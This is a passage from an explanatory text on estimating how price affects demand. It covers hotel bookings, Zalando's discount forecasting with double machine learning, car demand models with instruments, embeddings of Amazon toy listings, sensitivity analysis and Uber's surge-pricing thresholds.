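If later customers care less about price, that would help to explain why the hotels did not cut their prices as the date of the stay approached. An unsold room loses value as the hotel runs out of time to sell it, so the best price would tend to fall if all customers were equally sensitive to price. Instead, prices at the city hotel stayed about the same, and those at the resort hotel rose slightly.

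Sensitivity to price also varied by season. At the resort hotel, a one-euro increase reduced bookings by about 0.5 per cent for winter stays, 2.4 per cent for summer stays and 4.2 per cent for the rest of the year. A single estimate for the whole year would therefore be a poor guide to winter pricing.

### Customers who wait for a better price

Some customers who see a higher price postpone booking instead of giving up. In the trade-fair example, the hotel takes 40 fewer bookings on Wednesday than on Tuesday. If 10 of those 40 customers book later, the hotel loses only 30 bookings. The before-and-after comparison correctly measures the effect on that day's bookings but overstates the lasting loss.

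An earlier price rise can affect today's bookings in either direction. It raises them if customers who waited now return, and lowers them if people who would otherwise have kept looking have given up. To measure this, Garcia and colleagues added the price from eight days earlier to their preferred model:

| Hotel | Effect of price in the original model | Effect of today's price | Effect of the price eight days earlier |
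|---|---|---|---|
| City hotel | −1.49 | −3.22 | +1.63 |
| Resort hotel | −2.75 | −1.62 | −1.36 |

For each hotel, the two effects in the new model add up to roughly the original estimate, −1.59 for the city hotel and −2.98 for the resort hotel. This is expected if prices seldom change, because today's price is then usually the same as the price eight days ago. The original estimate is therefore closer to the effect of a lasting price change than a brief one. At the city hotel, a brief increase would reduce the day's bookings by about twice the original estimate, but some of the customers who didn't book that day would book later.

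The city hotel's result could also arise without customers waiting. Managers may have known about demand that the recommendations missed, and set high prices because of it. If that demand was still strong eight days later, a high price would be followed by higher bookings.

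## Fashion discounts: removing the predictable part of price and demand

Zalando, an online fashion retailer, discounts the clothes that sell slowly. As Kunz, Birr and colleagues explain in *Deep Learning based Forecasting* (2023), the company orders much of its stock before the season and can't reorder it, so discounts are an important way to avoid excess stock at the end. Gouttes (2024) reports in *Setting optimal prices during a sales event steered by humans* that best-sellers never get deep discounts, while slow sellers get very deep ones. High prices therefore go with strong demand, as they did at the hotel with trade fairs, and a model trained on these records can learn that discounts reduce sales.

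The study of nine European hotels chose its controls by predicting both the price and the bookings. *Double machine learning* extends this idea by using machine learning to predict price and sales from the recorded circumstances, then estimating the price effect from the differences between the actual and predicted values.

### Working with the leftovers

Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, explain the method with two equations. For discounts, they become

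sales = θ × discount + g(z) + u

discount = m(z) + v

Here z is the recorded circumstances, such as the season, brand, stock and recent sales. The coefficient θ is the effect of one more percentage point of discount, v is the part of the discount that the circumstances don't explain, and u is everything else that affects sales. The model is *partially linear* because the discount has a straight-line effect on sales, while g and m, the functions of the circumstances, can take any form. The method also assumes that u averages zero for every combination of circumstances and discount, which rules out unrecorded confounders.

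Among records with the same circumstances, average sales are θ × m(z) + g(z). Subtracting this average from the first equation removes g(z) and leaves

sales − predicted sales = θ × (discount − predicted discount) + u.

An analyst can therefore estimate θ in four steps:

1. Train a model to predict sales from the circumstances, without the discount.
2. Train another model to predict the discount from the same circumstances.
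3. Subtract each prediction from the actual figure.
4. Fit a line to the leftover sales against the leftover discounts. Its slope is the estimate of θ.

Suppose we have two weeks of sales data for each of two articles, one popular and one slow-selling. With no discount, the popular article sells 100 units a week and the slow one sells 20. Each percentage point of discount adds one sale a week for either article.

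| Article | Discount | Sales | Predicted discount | Predicted sales | Leftover discount | Leftover sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 0 | 100 | 10 | 110 | −10 | −10 |
| Popular | 20 | 120 | 10 | 110 | +10 | +10 |
| Slow | 40 | 60 | 50 | 70 | −10 | −10 |
| Slow | 60 | 80 | 50 | 70 | +10 | +10 |

A line fitted to the original discounts and sales has a slope of -0.6 sales per point of discount, which is the wrong sign. A line fitted to the leftovers has a slope of exactly 1 sale per point.

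### What goes wrong in an ordinary model

An ordinary regression of sales on the discount and popularity would also give 1. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues note in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) that the two procedures always agree in simple linear regression. But a model with many inputs usually needs *regularisation*, which pulls the learned effects toward zero so that the model doesn't fit noise. An ordinary forecasting model treats the discount like any other input and shrinks its effect too.

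Suppose a model estimates the discount effect in the example at 0.5, half its true value. At the discounts in the table, its predictions are wrong by only 5 sales. But if the company offered the popular article at 60 per cent off, the model would predict 135 sales instead of the true 160.

Shrinking the effects of the circumstances also distorts the discount effect. At the same discount, the popular article sells 80 more units than the slow one. If a model shrinks this difference to 60, the best-fitting discount effect falls from 1 to 0.6, because the model now attributes some of the popular article's extra sales to its small discount. If it shrinks the difference below 30, the best-fitting discount effect is negative.

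Double machine learning also relies on regularised predictions, but it is less sensitive to their errors. The next table compares it with an ordinary model that shrinks the effect of popularity. In double machine learning, both predictions shrink toward the overall averages by the same proportion. The true discount effect is 1.

| Shrinkage | Estimate from the ordinary model | Estimate from double machine learning |
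|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| One eighth | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| One sixteenth | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Each time the shrinkage halves, the ordinary model's error also halves, while the error of double machine learning falls to roughly a quarter. Its error depends on products of the prediction errors, and halving both errors in a product cuts the product to a quarter. Double machine learning still needs reasonably good predictions. At 25% shrinkage, it does no better than the ordinary model.

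The discount prediction is essential. If an analyst relates the leftover sales to the full discounts, the slope is only 0.2, even with perfect sales predictions. The sales predictions already include the effect of each article's usual discount, so subtracting them removes that effect from the sales, while the usual discount itself remains in the full discounts.

Overfitting causes a different error. A flexible model can memorise part of what was unusual about each week. If the sales model memorised half of each departure from normal sales, the leftovers would be 5 instead of 10, and the slope would be 0.5. *Cross-fitting* prevents this by never using a model to predict records it trained on. The analyst splits the records into two halves, trains the prediction models on one half and uses them to calculate the leftovers for the other, then swaps the halves so that every record contributes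 to the estimate.

### Simulated articles

Schultz, Stephan and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Forecasting for Pricing*, adapted the method to Zalando's forecasts. They used three transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. One predicts sales without the coming discount, one predicts the discount, and one produces a price elasticity for each article. The forecast is

sales = predicted sales × ((1 − discount) / (1 − predicted discount))^elasticity.

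If the first two networks predict 100 sales at a 20 per cent discount and the elasticity is −2, predicted sales at a 40 per cent discount are 100 × (0.6 / 0.8)^−2, or about 178.

Schultz and colleagues first tested the method on about 4,500 simulated articles whose true price effects they knew. Each week, the simulated seller checked whether an article was selling fast enough to run out by week 100. If it was selling too slowly, the seller might deepen the discount by ten percentage points. A change was more likely the further sales were from the target. Discounts were therefore deeper when an article was out of season. The researchers compared the method with an ordinary transformer that takes the discount as an input. The models predicted sales both at the discounts the seller chose and at alternatives from 0 to 50 per cent.

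| Model | Sales error, usual pricing | Sales error, changed prices | Error in the price effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 11.5 | 16.3 | 45.8 |
| Double machine learning | 10.0 | 12.4 | 25.0 |
| Same, without cross-fitting | 10.1 | 12.4 | 22.9 |
| Same, without the discount model | 11.0 | 20.5 | 89.1 |

Double machine learning almost halved the error in the price effect. Without the discount model, the error was nearly twice that of the ordinary transformer, although the two forecast about equally well under the usual pricing.

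Cross-fitting made no clear difference. Schultz and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: they had enough data to do without it, remaining confounding hid its benefit, or their way of combining forecasts cancelled that benefit out.

The simulation suited the method in other ways. The seller set discounts using stock and recent sales, both of which the models received, and randomness in its decisions kept some of the discount unpredictable. Schultz and colleagues also changed the formula so that sales responded linearly to price, as in the simulation, and gave the ordinary transformer the same advantage.

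### Cyber Week

Schultz and colleagues tested the models on real sales from Cyber Week, the sale in late November when many Zalando articles have unusually deep discounts. In the off-policy version, they removed earlier Cyber Weeks and the weeks on either side from the training data, and replaced them with other weeks from the same articles. In the on-policy version, the models trained on the original records. The error measure gives more weight to expensive articles, and a forecast of zero sales for everything would score 100.

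| Cyber Week | Double machine learning, off-policy | Ordinary transformer, off-policy | Double machine learning, on-policy | Ordinary transformer, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 61.5 | 80.0 | 60.0 | 54.7 |
| 2020 | 65.9 | 88.1 | 62.5 | 57.4 |
| 2019 | 63.6 | 63.2 | 61.9 | 57.3 |

When the training data left out earlier Cyber Weeks and their deep discounts, double machine learning was far more accurate than the ordinary transformer in 2020 and 2022, and about equally accurate in 2019. The transformer was more accurate in every year tested when the training data included earlier Cyber Weeks.

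The two-article example shows how this trade-off can arise. At the usual discounts, the model that shrinks the popularity difference to 60 is off by 4 sales on average when its discount effect is 0.6. With the true effect of 1, it would be off by 10, because the discount would no longer make up for the shrunken popularity effect. But if the company discounted the popular article by 60 per cent, the model would predict 138 sales with the wrong effect and 150 with the true one, against a true figure of 160. An ordinary model can use the discount as a clue to popularity, which helps for as long as the company keeps choosing discounts the same way. With complete records, unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, there would be no such trade-off, because the true effect would also give the best forecasts.

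But the off-policy results don't show that double machine learning estimated the price effect correctly. Schultz and colleagues report how much the elasticity network improved the 2022 forecasts, so the error without it can be calculated. The network that ignored the coming discount had an error of about 68, already 12 points lower than the ordinary transformer's. Applying the price effect reduced the error to 61.5, or to 64.7 in the version without a discount model. Most of the 18.5-point advantage over the transformer therefore came from a forecast that didn't use the new discount.

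Removing the same kind of three-week block from the training data also made the ordinary transformer less accurate in three control weeks of 2022 that Cyber Week did not affect. Double machine learning was 4 to 7 points more accurate in all three off-policy tests, so some of its advantage may come from being less sensitive to altered training data.

Cyber Week can also bring in customers for reasons other than the discounts, such as advertising or postponed purchases. A model that exaggerates the effect of discounts could therefore forecast the extra sales well by accident.

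### The right sign with the wrong size

Both models in these tests force predicted sales to fall as the price rises. The elasticity network in double machine learning can produce only negative numbers. The ordinary transformer is based on the model that Zalando has used in various versions since 2019. Kunz and colleagues describe that model, which represents demand as a curve made of seven straight pieces, each covering ten percentage points of discount. They prevented every piece from sloping downward as the discount grows, because confounding otherwise produced "counter intuitive" curves.

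The rule is reasonable for clothes. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, report an experiment in which Zalando blocked managers' discounts on randomly chosen groups of products. Where managers had wanted a discount, blocking it raised prices by about 14 per cent and reduced sales by 39 per cent. Those products may not be typical, but the direction of the effect is clear.

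Constraining the sign of the discount effect does not correct its size, though. In the two-article example, the line through the original records falls by 0.6 sales per point of discount. If the software allows only slopes of zero or more, the best fit is zero, so the model predicts that discounts have no effect on sales. An optimiser would then charge the highest price allowed, just as it would with the wrong sign. The constraint also makes confounding harder to notice, because an analyst who sees sales rise with price has a reason to look for it, while a weak negative effect looks plausible.

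Models can also overstate the effect of discounts when sellers discount in weeks with high demand. *Auditing World-Model Explanations in Retail Forecasting* (Iyer, 2026) simulated merchants who planned promotions for such weeks. A neural network that tracks each item from week to week correctly predicted higher sales for every deeper price cut, but it overstated the extra sales from promotions and price cuts by 33 to 40 per cent. The decision-tree method LightGBM overstated them by 26 per cent. A sign constraint would not have corrected either error. Confounding was probably not the only cause, because the two methods also overstated the effect somewhat, by 14 and 9 per cent respectively, when merchants planned promotions at random.

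### Trends that managers notice first

Double machine learning needs records of every confounder. Schultz and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have adjusted for all of them, and say they aim to improve forecasts, not to estimate the effect of discounts without bias.

Managers at Zalando can override the pricing algorithm, and their decisions probably introduce confounding that the data doesn't record. During the period that Huelden and colleagues studied, overridden prices accounted for about 7 per cent of daily prices and 15 per cent of revenue, and managers could only lower a price. Each manager specialises in one part of the range and follows fashion trends that are hard to turn into data. A manager may discount a style that is going out of fashion before the change is obvious in recent sales.

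Suppose this is why some weeks in the two-article example had deeper discounts, and that demand in those weeks was 30 sales lower at any given discount. The leftover sales would then be +5 in the weeks with smaller discounts and −5 in the weeks with deeper ones. Double machine learning would estimate that each point of discount reduces sales by 0.5, when it actually increases them by 1.

Better records of everything else could make this problem worse, as with the recommended prices at the nine hotels, because more of the leftover variation would then come from the managers. If the managers accepted the algorithm's discounts, there might be too little overlap.

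The experiments suggest that some managers have information the algorithm lacks, because blocking the overrides that Zalando's forecasts ranked in the better half reduced profit. Another explanation, from Huelden and colleagues, is that managers can exceed the limits the company places on the algorithm's price changes.

Ahrens and colleagues stress that double machine learning can't replace careful thought about these assumptions. They also show that reasonable choices of prediction model can lead to different conclusions, as happened with the cereal prices.

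A large dataset may include too few separate price changes, even when it records every confounder. Cadahia Delgado (2026), in *Across-Design Uncertainty in Short Pricing Panels*, applied a version of double machine learning to simulated products sold in six regions for 120 weeks. Each product's list price changed only ten times, by 3 to 7.5 per cent. With gradient-boosted trees as the prediction model, 97.6 per cent of the variance in the estimation error came from differences between the price histories, and 2.4 per cent came from random changes in demand within one history.

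The usual confidence interval calculations use a single price history, so they miss most of this uncertainty. Adding independently priced products provides new price histories, but adding regions with the same list price doesn't. When Cadahia Delgado used the differences between such products to widen the intervals, the share of intervals that contained the true effect rose from 47 to 93 per cent. This worked when all products had the same true elasticity. If elasticities differ, the method can't distinguish those differences from estimation errors.

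Zalando has an advantage here because it can set a separate discount for each of hundreds of thousands of articles. But during Cyber Week, many discounts increase at the same time, and all 410,500 articles in the 2022 test went through the same Cyber Week.

### What Zalando uses now

*High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (Birr, Huelden and colleagues, 2026) describes Zalando's current pricing systems. Neither of the two main demand forecasters uses double machine learning. The company still uses a transformer to make weekly forecasts outside sales events. For sales events, which take up about 35 per cent of the year, it uses LightGBM to make daily forecasts. LightGBM receives the discount as an ordinary input, with a constraint that a deeper discount can't lower predicted sales.

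The company chose LightGBM after comparing forecasts with actual sales at the discounts it had charged. LightGBM's average error was 0.574, compared with 0.735 for daily forecasts derived from the weekly transformer. This on-policy test is a poor measure of the size of the price effect. Gouttes warns in her talk that the company's past discounts bias the data it uses for evaluation as well as for training.

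In a simulation with known elasticities, Birr and colleagues trained two versions of LightGBM, one on squared error and one on Tweedie loss, a measure suited to sales data with many zeros. Their forecast accuracy was very similar, but the squared-error version underestimated the median elasticity by 9 per cent and the Tweedie version overestimated it by 8 per cent. These errors are fairly small for ordinary models, although a median can hide larger errors for individual articles.

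The difference mattered more once an optimiser used the forecasts to choose discounts. Birr and colleagues compared the results with those from discounts chosen using the true demand figures. The squared-error version predicted 15 per cent more short-term profit than that benchmark, but its discounts earned 7 per cent less. The Tweedie version predicted 6 per cent less and earned 8 per cent less. The company uses Tweedie loss, which gave profit predictions much closer to the profits earned.

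Zalando then tested the whole system in 23 live experiments across 12 countries in 2023 and 2024. Each experiment divided articles at random into two groups. The new system set discounts for one group, and the previous process, in which people adjusted an algorithm's discounts by hand, set them for the other. The combined results were:

| Outcome | Change under the new system | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
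| Profit | +6.0% | +0.8% to +11.0% |
| Revenue after returns | +2.2% | −0.8% to +5.3% |
| Items sold after returns | +0.6% | −3.1% to +4.3% |

This is good evidence that the new system increased profit, and Zalando now uses it for most of its algorithmic pricing during sales events. The experiments don't show how much the demand model contributed, because the new system also had a different optimiser and less manual work. They also didn't compare LightGBM with double machine learning, so a more accurate estimate of the price effect might have increased profit further.

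The random assignment could also help Zalando measure the effect of price on demand. Assigning an article to the new system can change its discount, and the assignment does not depend on the article's demand, so it could serve as an instrument. The instrument would be weak if the new system raised some discounts and lowered others, leaving the average almost unchanged. The experiment that blocked managers' discounts avoided this problem because all the price changes it directly caused were increases.

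## Cars and toys: when product quality is missing from the data

Zalando's records include each article's recent sales, which help its models recognise popular clothes. An economist comparing different cars may have much less information. The data might list a car's horsepower and size but leave out its styling, comfort and reputation. Cars that are better in these ways cost more and still sell well, so a model can estimate that high prices barely deter buyers. The confounder here is *unrecorded quality*, which varies between products, whereas the hotel's trade fairs affected some dates and not others.

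*Automobile Prices in Market Equilibrium* (Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes, 1995) dealt with this problem in the American car market. Economists have since used its approach, known as BLP, to study mergers, new products and trade policy.

### A demand equation with a term for unrecorded quality

The simplest model of this kind is the *logit*. It gives every car an average appeal:

appeal = α × price + value of recorded features + ξ

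Here α is the price coefficient, which is negative if buyers dislike paying, and ξ is unrecorded quality. Each buyer adds a random personal taste to the appeal of each car, then picks the best one or buys none. Not buying has an average appeal of zero. If the personal tastes follow a particular distribution, a car's market share is proportional to e^appeal, and the share of people who buy nothing is proportional to e^0, which is 1. Dividing the first share by the second and taking logarithms gives

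log(car's share) − log(share who buy nothing) = α × price + value of recorded features + ξ.

This is an ordinary regression equation, with unrecorded quality as its error term. Suppose two cars have the same recorded features, and α is −0.2 per thousand dollars. The better car costs 2,000 dollars more, which lowers its appeal by 0.4, but its unrecorded quality adds 0.5. It sells about 11 per cent more than the cheaper car (e^0.1 is 1.105), so comparing the two would wrongly suggest that a higher price raises demand.

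A car's price elasticity in this model is α × price × (1 − share). Each car's share is tiny, so the elasticity is roughly α × price, or −2 for a 10,000-dollar car in this example. The elasticity is a rough check on the estimates, because a company that maximises profit would raise any price at which it is between 0 and −1.

### The price coefficient under six methods

In *Post-Selection and Post-Regularization Inference in Linear Models with Many Controls and Instruments*, Chernozhukov, Hansen and Spindler (2015) fitted this equation to the original car data. They started with the five controls from the 1995 paper: a constant, air conditioning, horsepower relative to weight, miles per dollar of fuel, and size.

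The instruments are the features of other cars. A car with many similar rivals usually has to be cheaper, whatever its own quality. For each car, the economists summed each control over the same maker's other models, then over all other makers' models, which gives ten instruments. (Summing the constant counts the cars.) The instruments are valid only if a car's unrecorded quality is unrelated to the recorded features of other cars.

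Theory doesn't determine which features belong in the equation or in what form. Chernozhukov, Hansen and Spindler therefore also tried 24 controls, including squares, cubes and combinations of the original controls, and 48 instruments built from them. They used LASSO to choose among these, much as the study of nine European hotels did. A longer companion paper, *Valid Post-Selection and Post-Regularization Inference* (2015), has the full results. The last column counts the cars with an estimated elasticity between 0 and −1, with each model counted once for every year it was on sale.

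| Method | Price coefficient (standard error) | Cars with an implausible elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression, 5 controls | −0.089 (0.004) | 1,502 |
| Ordinary regression, 24 controls | −0.099 (0.005) | 1,405 |
| 10 instruments, 5 controls | −0.142 (0.012) | 670 |
| 48 instruments, 24 controls | −0.127 (0.014) | 874 |
| LASSO selection from 10 instruments and 5 controls | −0.185 (0.014) | 139 |
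| LASSO selection from 48 instruments and 24 controls | −0.221 (0.015) | 12 |

A car's elasticity is implausible when its price is below 1 divided by the absolute value of the coefficient. With prices in thousands of 1983 dollars, this cutoff is about $11,200 for the first row, $7,000 for the third and $4,500 for the last.

The sign never reverses in these data. But if the last row is right, the ordinary regression finds only 40 per cent of the true price effect. Adding more recorded features to that regression makes little difference, presumably because squares and combinations of horsepower and size still don't measure comfort. Using all 48 instruments moves the estimate back toward the ordinary regression's estimate, as happens when a first stage has too many instruments. LASSO kept only four instruments, whether it chose from ten or 48.

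The drop in the number of implausible cars is encouraging, but it can't show that −0.221 is correct. Any coefficient far enough below zero would pass the check, including one that greatly exaggerates the effect of price. The simple logit also makes elasticity proportional to price, so demand for the cheapest cars always appears the least price-sensitive, even though people who buy cheap cars may be especially careful with money. Fuller versions of BLP let price sensitivity differ between buyers.

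Later work on the same data also finds that ignoring unrecorded quality makes the estimated price effect too small, but estimates of its correct size differ. *Testing for Endogeneity* (2026) compares models that treat price as endogenous with models that don't. The data favour the first kind, which also give a larger price effect. However, adding nonlinear controls made the effect smaller, whereas the larger set of controls and instruments made it larger in the LASSO estimates.

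Another problem is that carmakers choose features as well as prices. A luxury maker may give all its models both powerful engines and fine interiors. The engines of its other models would then be correlated with any one model's unrecorded quality, and would fail as instruments. Petrin, Ponder and Seo (2022), in *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Demand Models*, found a strong positive correlation between recorded and unrecorded quality in the 1995 data. In their estimates, allowing for this correlation doubled the average price elasticity and halved the average markup. Their method assumes that makers choose features to maximise expected profit and that the makers' mistakes are unrelated to what they knew at the time.

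### Turning photos and text into controls

An analyst can also try to record more of the missing quality. Online shops show buyers a photo and written description of each product, and neural networks can convert both into numbers. In *Adventures in Demand Analysis Using AI*, Bach, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2024) did this for 9,613 toy cars on Amazon.

Their records run from April to December 2023, which they divided into nine four-week periods with a week between them. The price is the lowest offer for a new toy, excluding shipping. Amazon doesn't publish sales figures, so they used its sales ranking and estimated how the logarithm of 1/rank changes with the logarithm of price. An earlier study of toys on Amazon suggests doubling the estimated coefficient to get a rough price elasticity.

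They prepared the descriptions as follows:

1. Take a language model and an image model that have already learned by filling in hidden words or hidden patches of pictures. Use them to turn each toy's text and photo into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*.
2. Add a layer that predicts the toy's price and sales rank from the embedding. Adjust the whole network to make these predictions more accurate, a step called *fine-tuning*.
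3. Compress the embedding to 256 numbers. For some models, reduce it further to five scores for how closely the toy resembles the typical member of each of five groups, such as oversized truck playsets or small cars from films.

Double machine learning needs predictions of both price and rank, so it makes sense to fine-tune for them. Bach and colleagues then subtracted the predictions from the actual prices and ranks, and compared the leftover ranks with the leftover prices.

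| Controls | Price coefficient (standard error) | Rough elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions and other listing details | 0 to −0.2 | 0 to −0.4 |
| Previous period's price and rank | −0.542 (0.041) | −1.1 |
| All of these, in a linear model | −0.528 (0.040) | −1.1 |
| All of these, with boosted trees | −0.538 (0.038) | −1.1 |

When the model used the descriptions but no sales history, the estimated effect of price was almost zero, which Bach and colleagues consider implausible. The estimated effect was much stronger when the model used the previous period's price and rank instead, and adding the descriptions to these barely changed it.

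Together, the descriptions and the fixed details in the listing explained 65 per cent of the variation in price between toys and 51 per cent of the variation in rank, but essentially none of the changes from one period to the next. Once a model has the previous price and rank, mostly those changes are left to explain, and a description that stays the same can't account for a link between a change in price and a change in rank.

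Past rank probably also reflects things that no description contains, such as how prominently Amazon displays the toy. A new toy has no past rank, so anyone pricing one from its photo and text would have to rely on the model without past ranks, which gave the least credible estimates.

The better estimates still depend on sellers not reacting to temporary changes in demand within a period. Bach and colleagues think such reactions are weak because prices often stay the same for long stretches while ranks keep moving. But the recorded price can rise without any seller changing their price. If a toy suddenly becomes popular and the cheapest seller runs out, the recorded price rises to the next-lowest offer. That would make buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. Bach and colleagues looked for an instrument to deal with such problems but found no credible one.

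### Some toys are more price-sensitive than others

The descriptions were more useful for showing which toys' buyers care most about price. When Bach and colleagues let the price effect vary, the coefficients ranged from about −1.4 to nearly zero, which corresponds to elasticities between −2.8 and 0. The average coefficient was −0.643, or an elasticity of about −1.3. (The paper's text gives an average elasticity near −2.1, which doesn't match its own table.)

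Demand was more sensitive to price for toys that had been expensive or had ranked well. A toy whose previous price was one standard deviation above average had a price coefficient 0.167 lower, and for previous rank the difference was 0.226. Some of the difference for rank could come from how ranks are converted into sales, because the factor of two may not apply equally to bestsellers and slow sellers.

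Demand seemed less sensitive to price for toys that resembled cars from films, and more sensitive for those that resembled truck playsets or die-cast classics. The evidence for these differences is weaker. A joint test of the five similarity scores gave a p-value of 0.031 with the linear models and 0.077 with boosted trees.

### When the description misses what buyers see

A photo may not show that the wheels fall off, and double machine learning can't recover information that the description never had.

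In *From Unstructured Data to Demand Counterfactuals*, Christensen and Compiani (2026) study what happens when economists treat embeddings as if they were the real product attributes. They point out that Bach and colleagues do this. Christensen and Compiani focus on *substitution*, meaning which products people switch to when one becomes more expensive or disappears.

If the embeddings are poor, the demand model gives them little weight and behaves like the simple logit, in which buyers of a discontinued product switch to the remaining products in proportion to market share. If a cheap hatchback were discontinued, its buyers would be as likely to switch to a luxury saloon as to another hatchback with the same market share.

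Christensen and Compiani checked this with an experiment in which people gave their first and second choices. They fitted the model to the first choices and predicted which product would replace each one if it were unavailable. The usual method identified the closest substitute 40 per cent of the time, and their correction raised this to 70 per cent. The correction works because incomplete embeddings also make the model fit the observed choices worse, and the pattern of misfit contains information about the error in the prediction.

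They also provide tests for whether a set of embeddings is good enough, and in the experiment these tests picked out the set that predicted second choices best. Neither the correction nor the tests deal with confounded prices, so the method still needs instruments or a separate constant for each product.

### When the description contains the price

An embedding can also capture price itself. *Studying Product Competition Using Representation Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) builds embeddings from shopping baskets, giving similar numbers to products bought alongside similar items. In its bottled water example, shoppers may treat Aquafina and Dasani as interchangeable partly because they cost about the same, while VOSS is much more expensive. One of the numbers in the embedding could then be little more than the price, and the demand model would attribute part of the price effect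 to that number.

The benchmark for these estimates has a separate constant for every product, which absorbs all of the product's lasting quality, whether or not anyone recorded it. Its coefficient on log price was −3.145. Ordinary embeddings gave −2.795, which fits the concern that they had absorbed part of the price effect. Embeddings trained to leave out price gave −3.518.

Chen and colleagues conclude that removing price makes the elasticities more accurate, but these figures don't show which kind of embedding is better. The two estimates are equally far from the benchmark, one above it and one below, and the benchmark has a standard error of 0.272.

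Removing everything related to price would be a mistake, because quality is related to price and the model needs to adjust for it. For the toys, fine-tuning trains the embeddings to predict price better. This removes more of the confounding from quality visible in the listing but, as with better records at Zalando, it can make the remaining confounding worse. For example, if a tenth of the variation in price reflects quality that no description captures, and the descriptions explain 65 per cent of the variation, this hidden quality makes up 29 per cent of what remains (0.10 / 0.35).

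### How strong would a hidden factor have to be?

Analysts cannot prove that their data include every relevant factor, but they can use *sensitivity analysis* to calculate how strongly a missing factor would have to be related to price and sales to change the conclusion. For a linear model, the calculation follows from the omitted-variable formula.

Here, price and sales mean what remains of each after removing the effect of the recorded controls, and u is a hidden factor with a variance of 1. A is the share of the variation in price that u explains. B is the share that u explains of the variation in sales that price doesn't. The bias in the formula is γ × Cov(price, u) / Var(price), where γ is the effect of u on sales.

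From the definition of A, the covariance is √A times the standard deviation of leftover price (ignoring the sign). The part of u unrelated to price has a variance of 1 − A. From the definition of B, γ² × (1 − A) therefore equals B × r², where r is the standard deviation of the errors in the regression of leftover sales on leftover price. Putting these together gives

size of bias = √(A × B / (1 − A)) × r / (standard deviation of leftover price).

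An analyst can estimate the last ratio without the original data by multiplying the ordinary standard error of the price coefficient by the square root of the number of observations. In the linear model of toy cars with all the controls, the coefficient was −0.528, with a standard error of 0.040. With 24,895 observations, the ratio is about 0.040 × 157.8 = 6.3.

To account for the whole estimate, the bias must be 0.528. Dividing by 6.3 and squaring gives

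A × B / (1 − A) = 0.0070.

Many combinations satisfy this equation:

| Share of leftover price variation explained (A) | Share of leftover sales variation needed (B) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 69% |
| 2% | 34% |
| 8% | 8% |
| 20% | 2.8% |

A hidden factor that explained 8 per cent of the variation in both price and sales could bring the estimate to zero. A factor that explained less than about 0.7 per cent of the price variation could not, however strongly it affected sales. These thresholds are approximate because the published standard error allows for repeated observations of the same toy and may differ from the ordinary standard error. Bach and colleagues refer to the bounds in *Long Story Short*, which also apply to machine-learned models.

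Whether 8 per cent is a lot depends on the comparison. Adding the descriptions and other listing details to past price and rank moved the coefficient by 0.014, so a hidden factor would have to matter far more than all those details combined. But leaving out past price and rank moved it by more than 0.3.

Unrecorded quality raises both price and sales, so it pushes the estimated coefficient up toward zero or above it. If quality were the hidden factor and explained 8 per cent of the variation in each, the true coefficient would be about −1.06, twice the estimate. For the true effect to be zero, the hidden factor would have to coincide with lower prices and higher sales, as an advertising campaign run during a price cut would.

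The size of the effect is much less robust than its sign. Multiplying the coefficient of −0.528 by the factor of two gives an elasticity of −1.06, so a seller would lose a little revenue by raising the price. But if the coefficient were off by 0.028, the true elasticity could be −1, where a small price change leaves revenue the same. An error of that size could come from ordinary sampling error or from a hidden factor that explained less than half a per cent of the leftover variation in both price and sales.

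## Ride-hailing and rival sellers: what price experiments settle and what they miss

A company that sets its own prices can change them for reasons unrelated to demand, so it doesn't have to guess how strong a hidden factor might be. Uber once did this by accident because its software rounded fares.

Uber's surge pricing multiplies the normal fare when people looking for a ride outnumber the drivers nearby. Suppose 1,000 people open the app on a quiet evening, and 62 per cent of them request a ride at the normal fare. After a concert, 2,500 people open it, the fare is two and a half times as high, and 39 per cent request a ride. Requests rise from 620 to 975, so a model trained on fares and requests would learn that higher fares attract riders.

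The crowd sizes are invented, but the percentages are averages from *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus* (Cohen, Hahn and colleagues, 2016). The paper covers UberX, the company's main service, in Chicago, Los Angeles, New York and San Francisco during the first 24 weeks of 2015. Uber also recorded the people who opened the app and left without requesting a ride, which most sellers can't do. Dividing requests by app openings removes the effect of the crowd's size, so even an ordinary comparison of these records gave a price effect with the right sign. The size of that effect could still be wrong, because people who open the app in a rainstorm may have fewer alternatives than people who open it on a dry afternoon.

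### Fares on either side of a rounding threshold

Uber's software calculated a continuous surge score from local supply and demand, then rounded it to the nearest tenth. A score of 1.249 gave a fare of 1.2 times the normal one, and a score of 1.251 gave 1.3 times. Riders just below and just above the 1.25 threshold faced almost the same conditions but different fares. Economists call a comparison of these two groups a *regression discontinuity*.

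Cohen and colleagues started with about 54 million sessions, each covering one person's attempt to get a ride. They dropped those in which other rules had overridden the surge score, which left about 48 million. At the 1.25 threshold, the fare rose by 8.3 per cent and the share of people requesting a ride fell by about 3 per cent, an elasticity of −0.36. Requests also fell at the 12 other thresholds they plotted. The combined elasticity across thresholds was −0.55, with a standard error of 0.02. Los Angeles had the weakest response of the four cities, at −0.33.

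The main assumption is that nothing else affecting requests jumps at the threshold. Riders can't see the score, so they can't arrange to be on the cheaper side. But pickup times were about eight seconds shorter just above the thresholds, partly because fewer people were requesting rides. Shorter waits attract riders, which offsets part of the effect of the higher fare. Adjusting for wait times made the estimated price effect slightly stronger.

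Rounding also lets researchers measure the confounding. Everyone with a score between 1.25 and 1.35 saw the same fare, so any difference in requests within that range must come from the conditions behind the score. Cohen and colleagues found that, at a fixed fare, raising the score from 1 to 3 would increase the share of people requesting a ride by only about 2 percentage points. This helps explain why the ordinary comparison came close to the threshold estimates.

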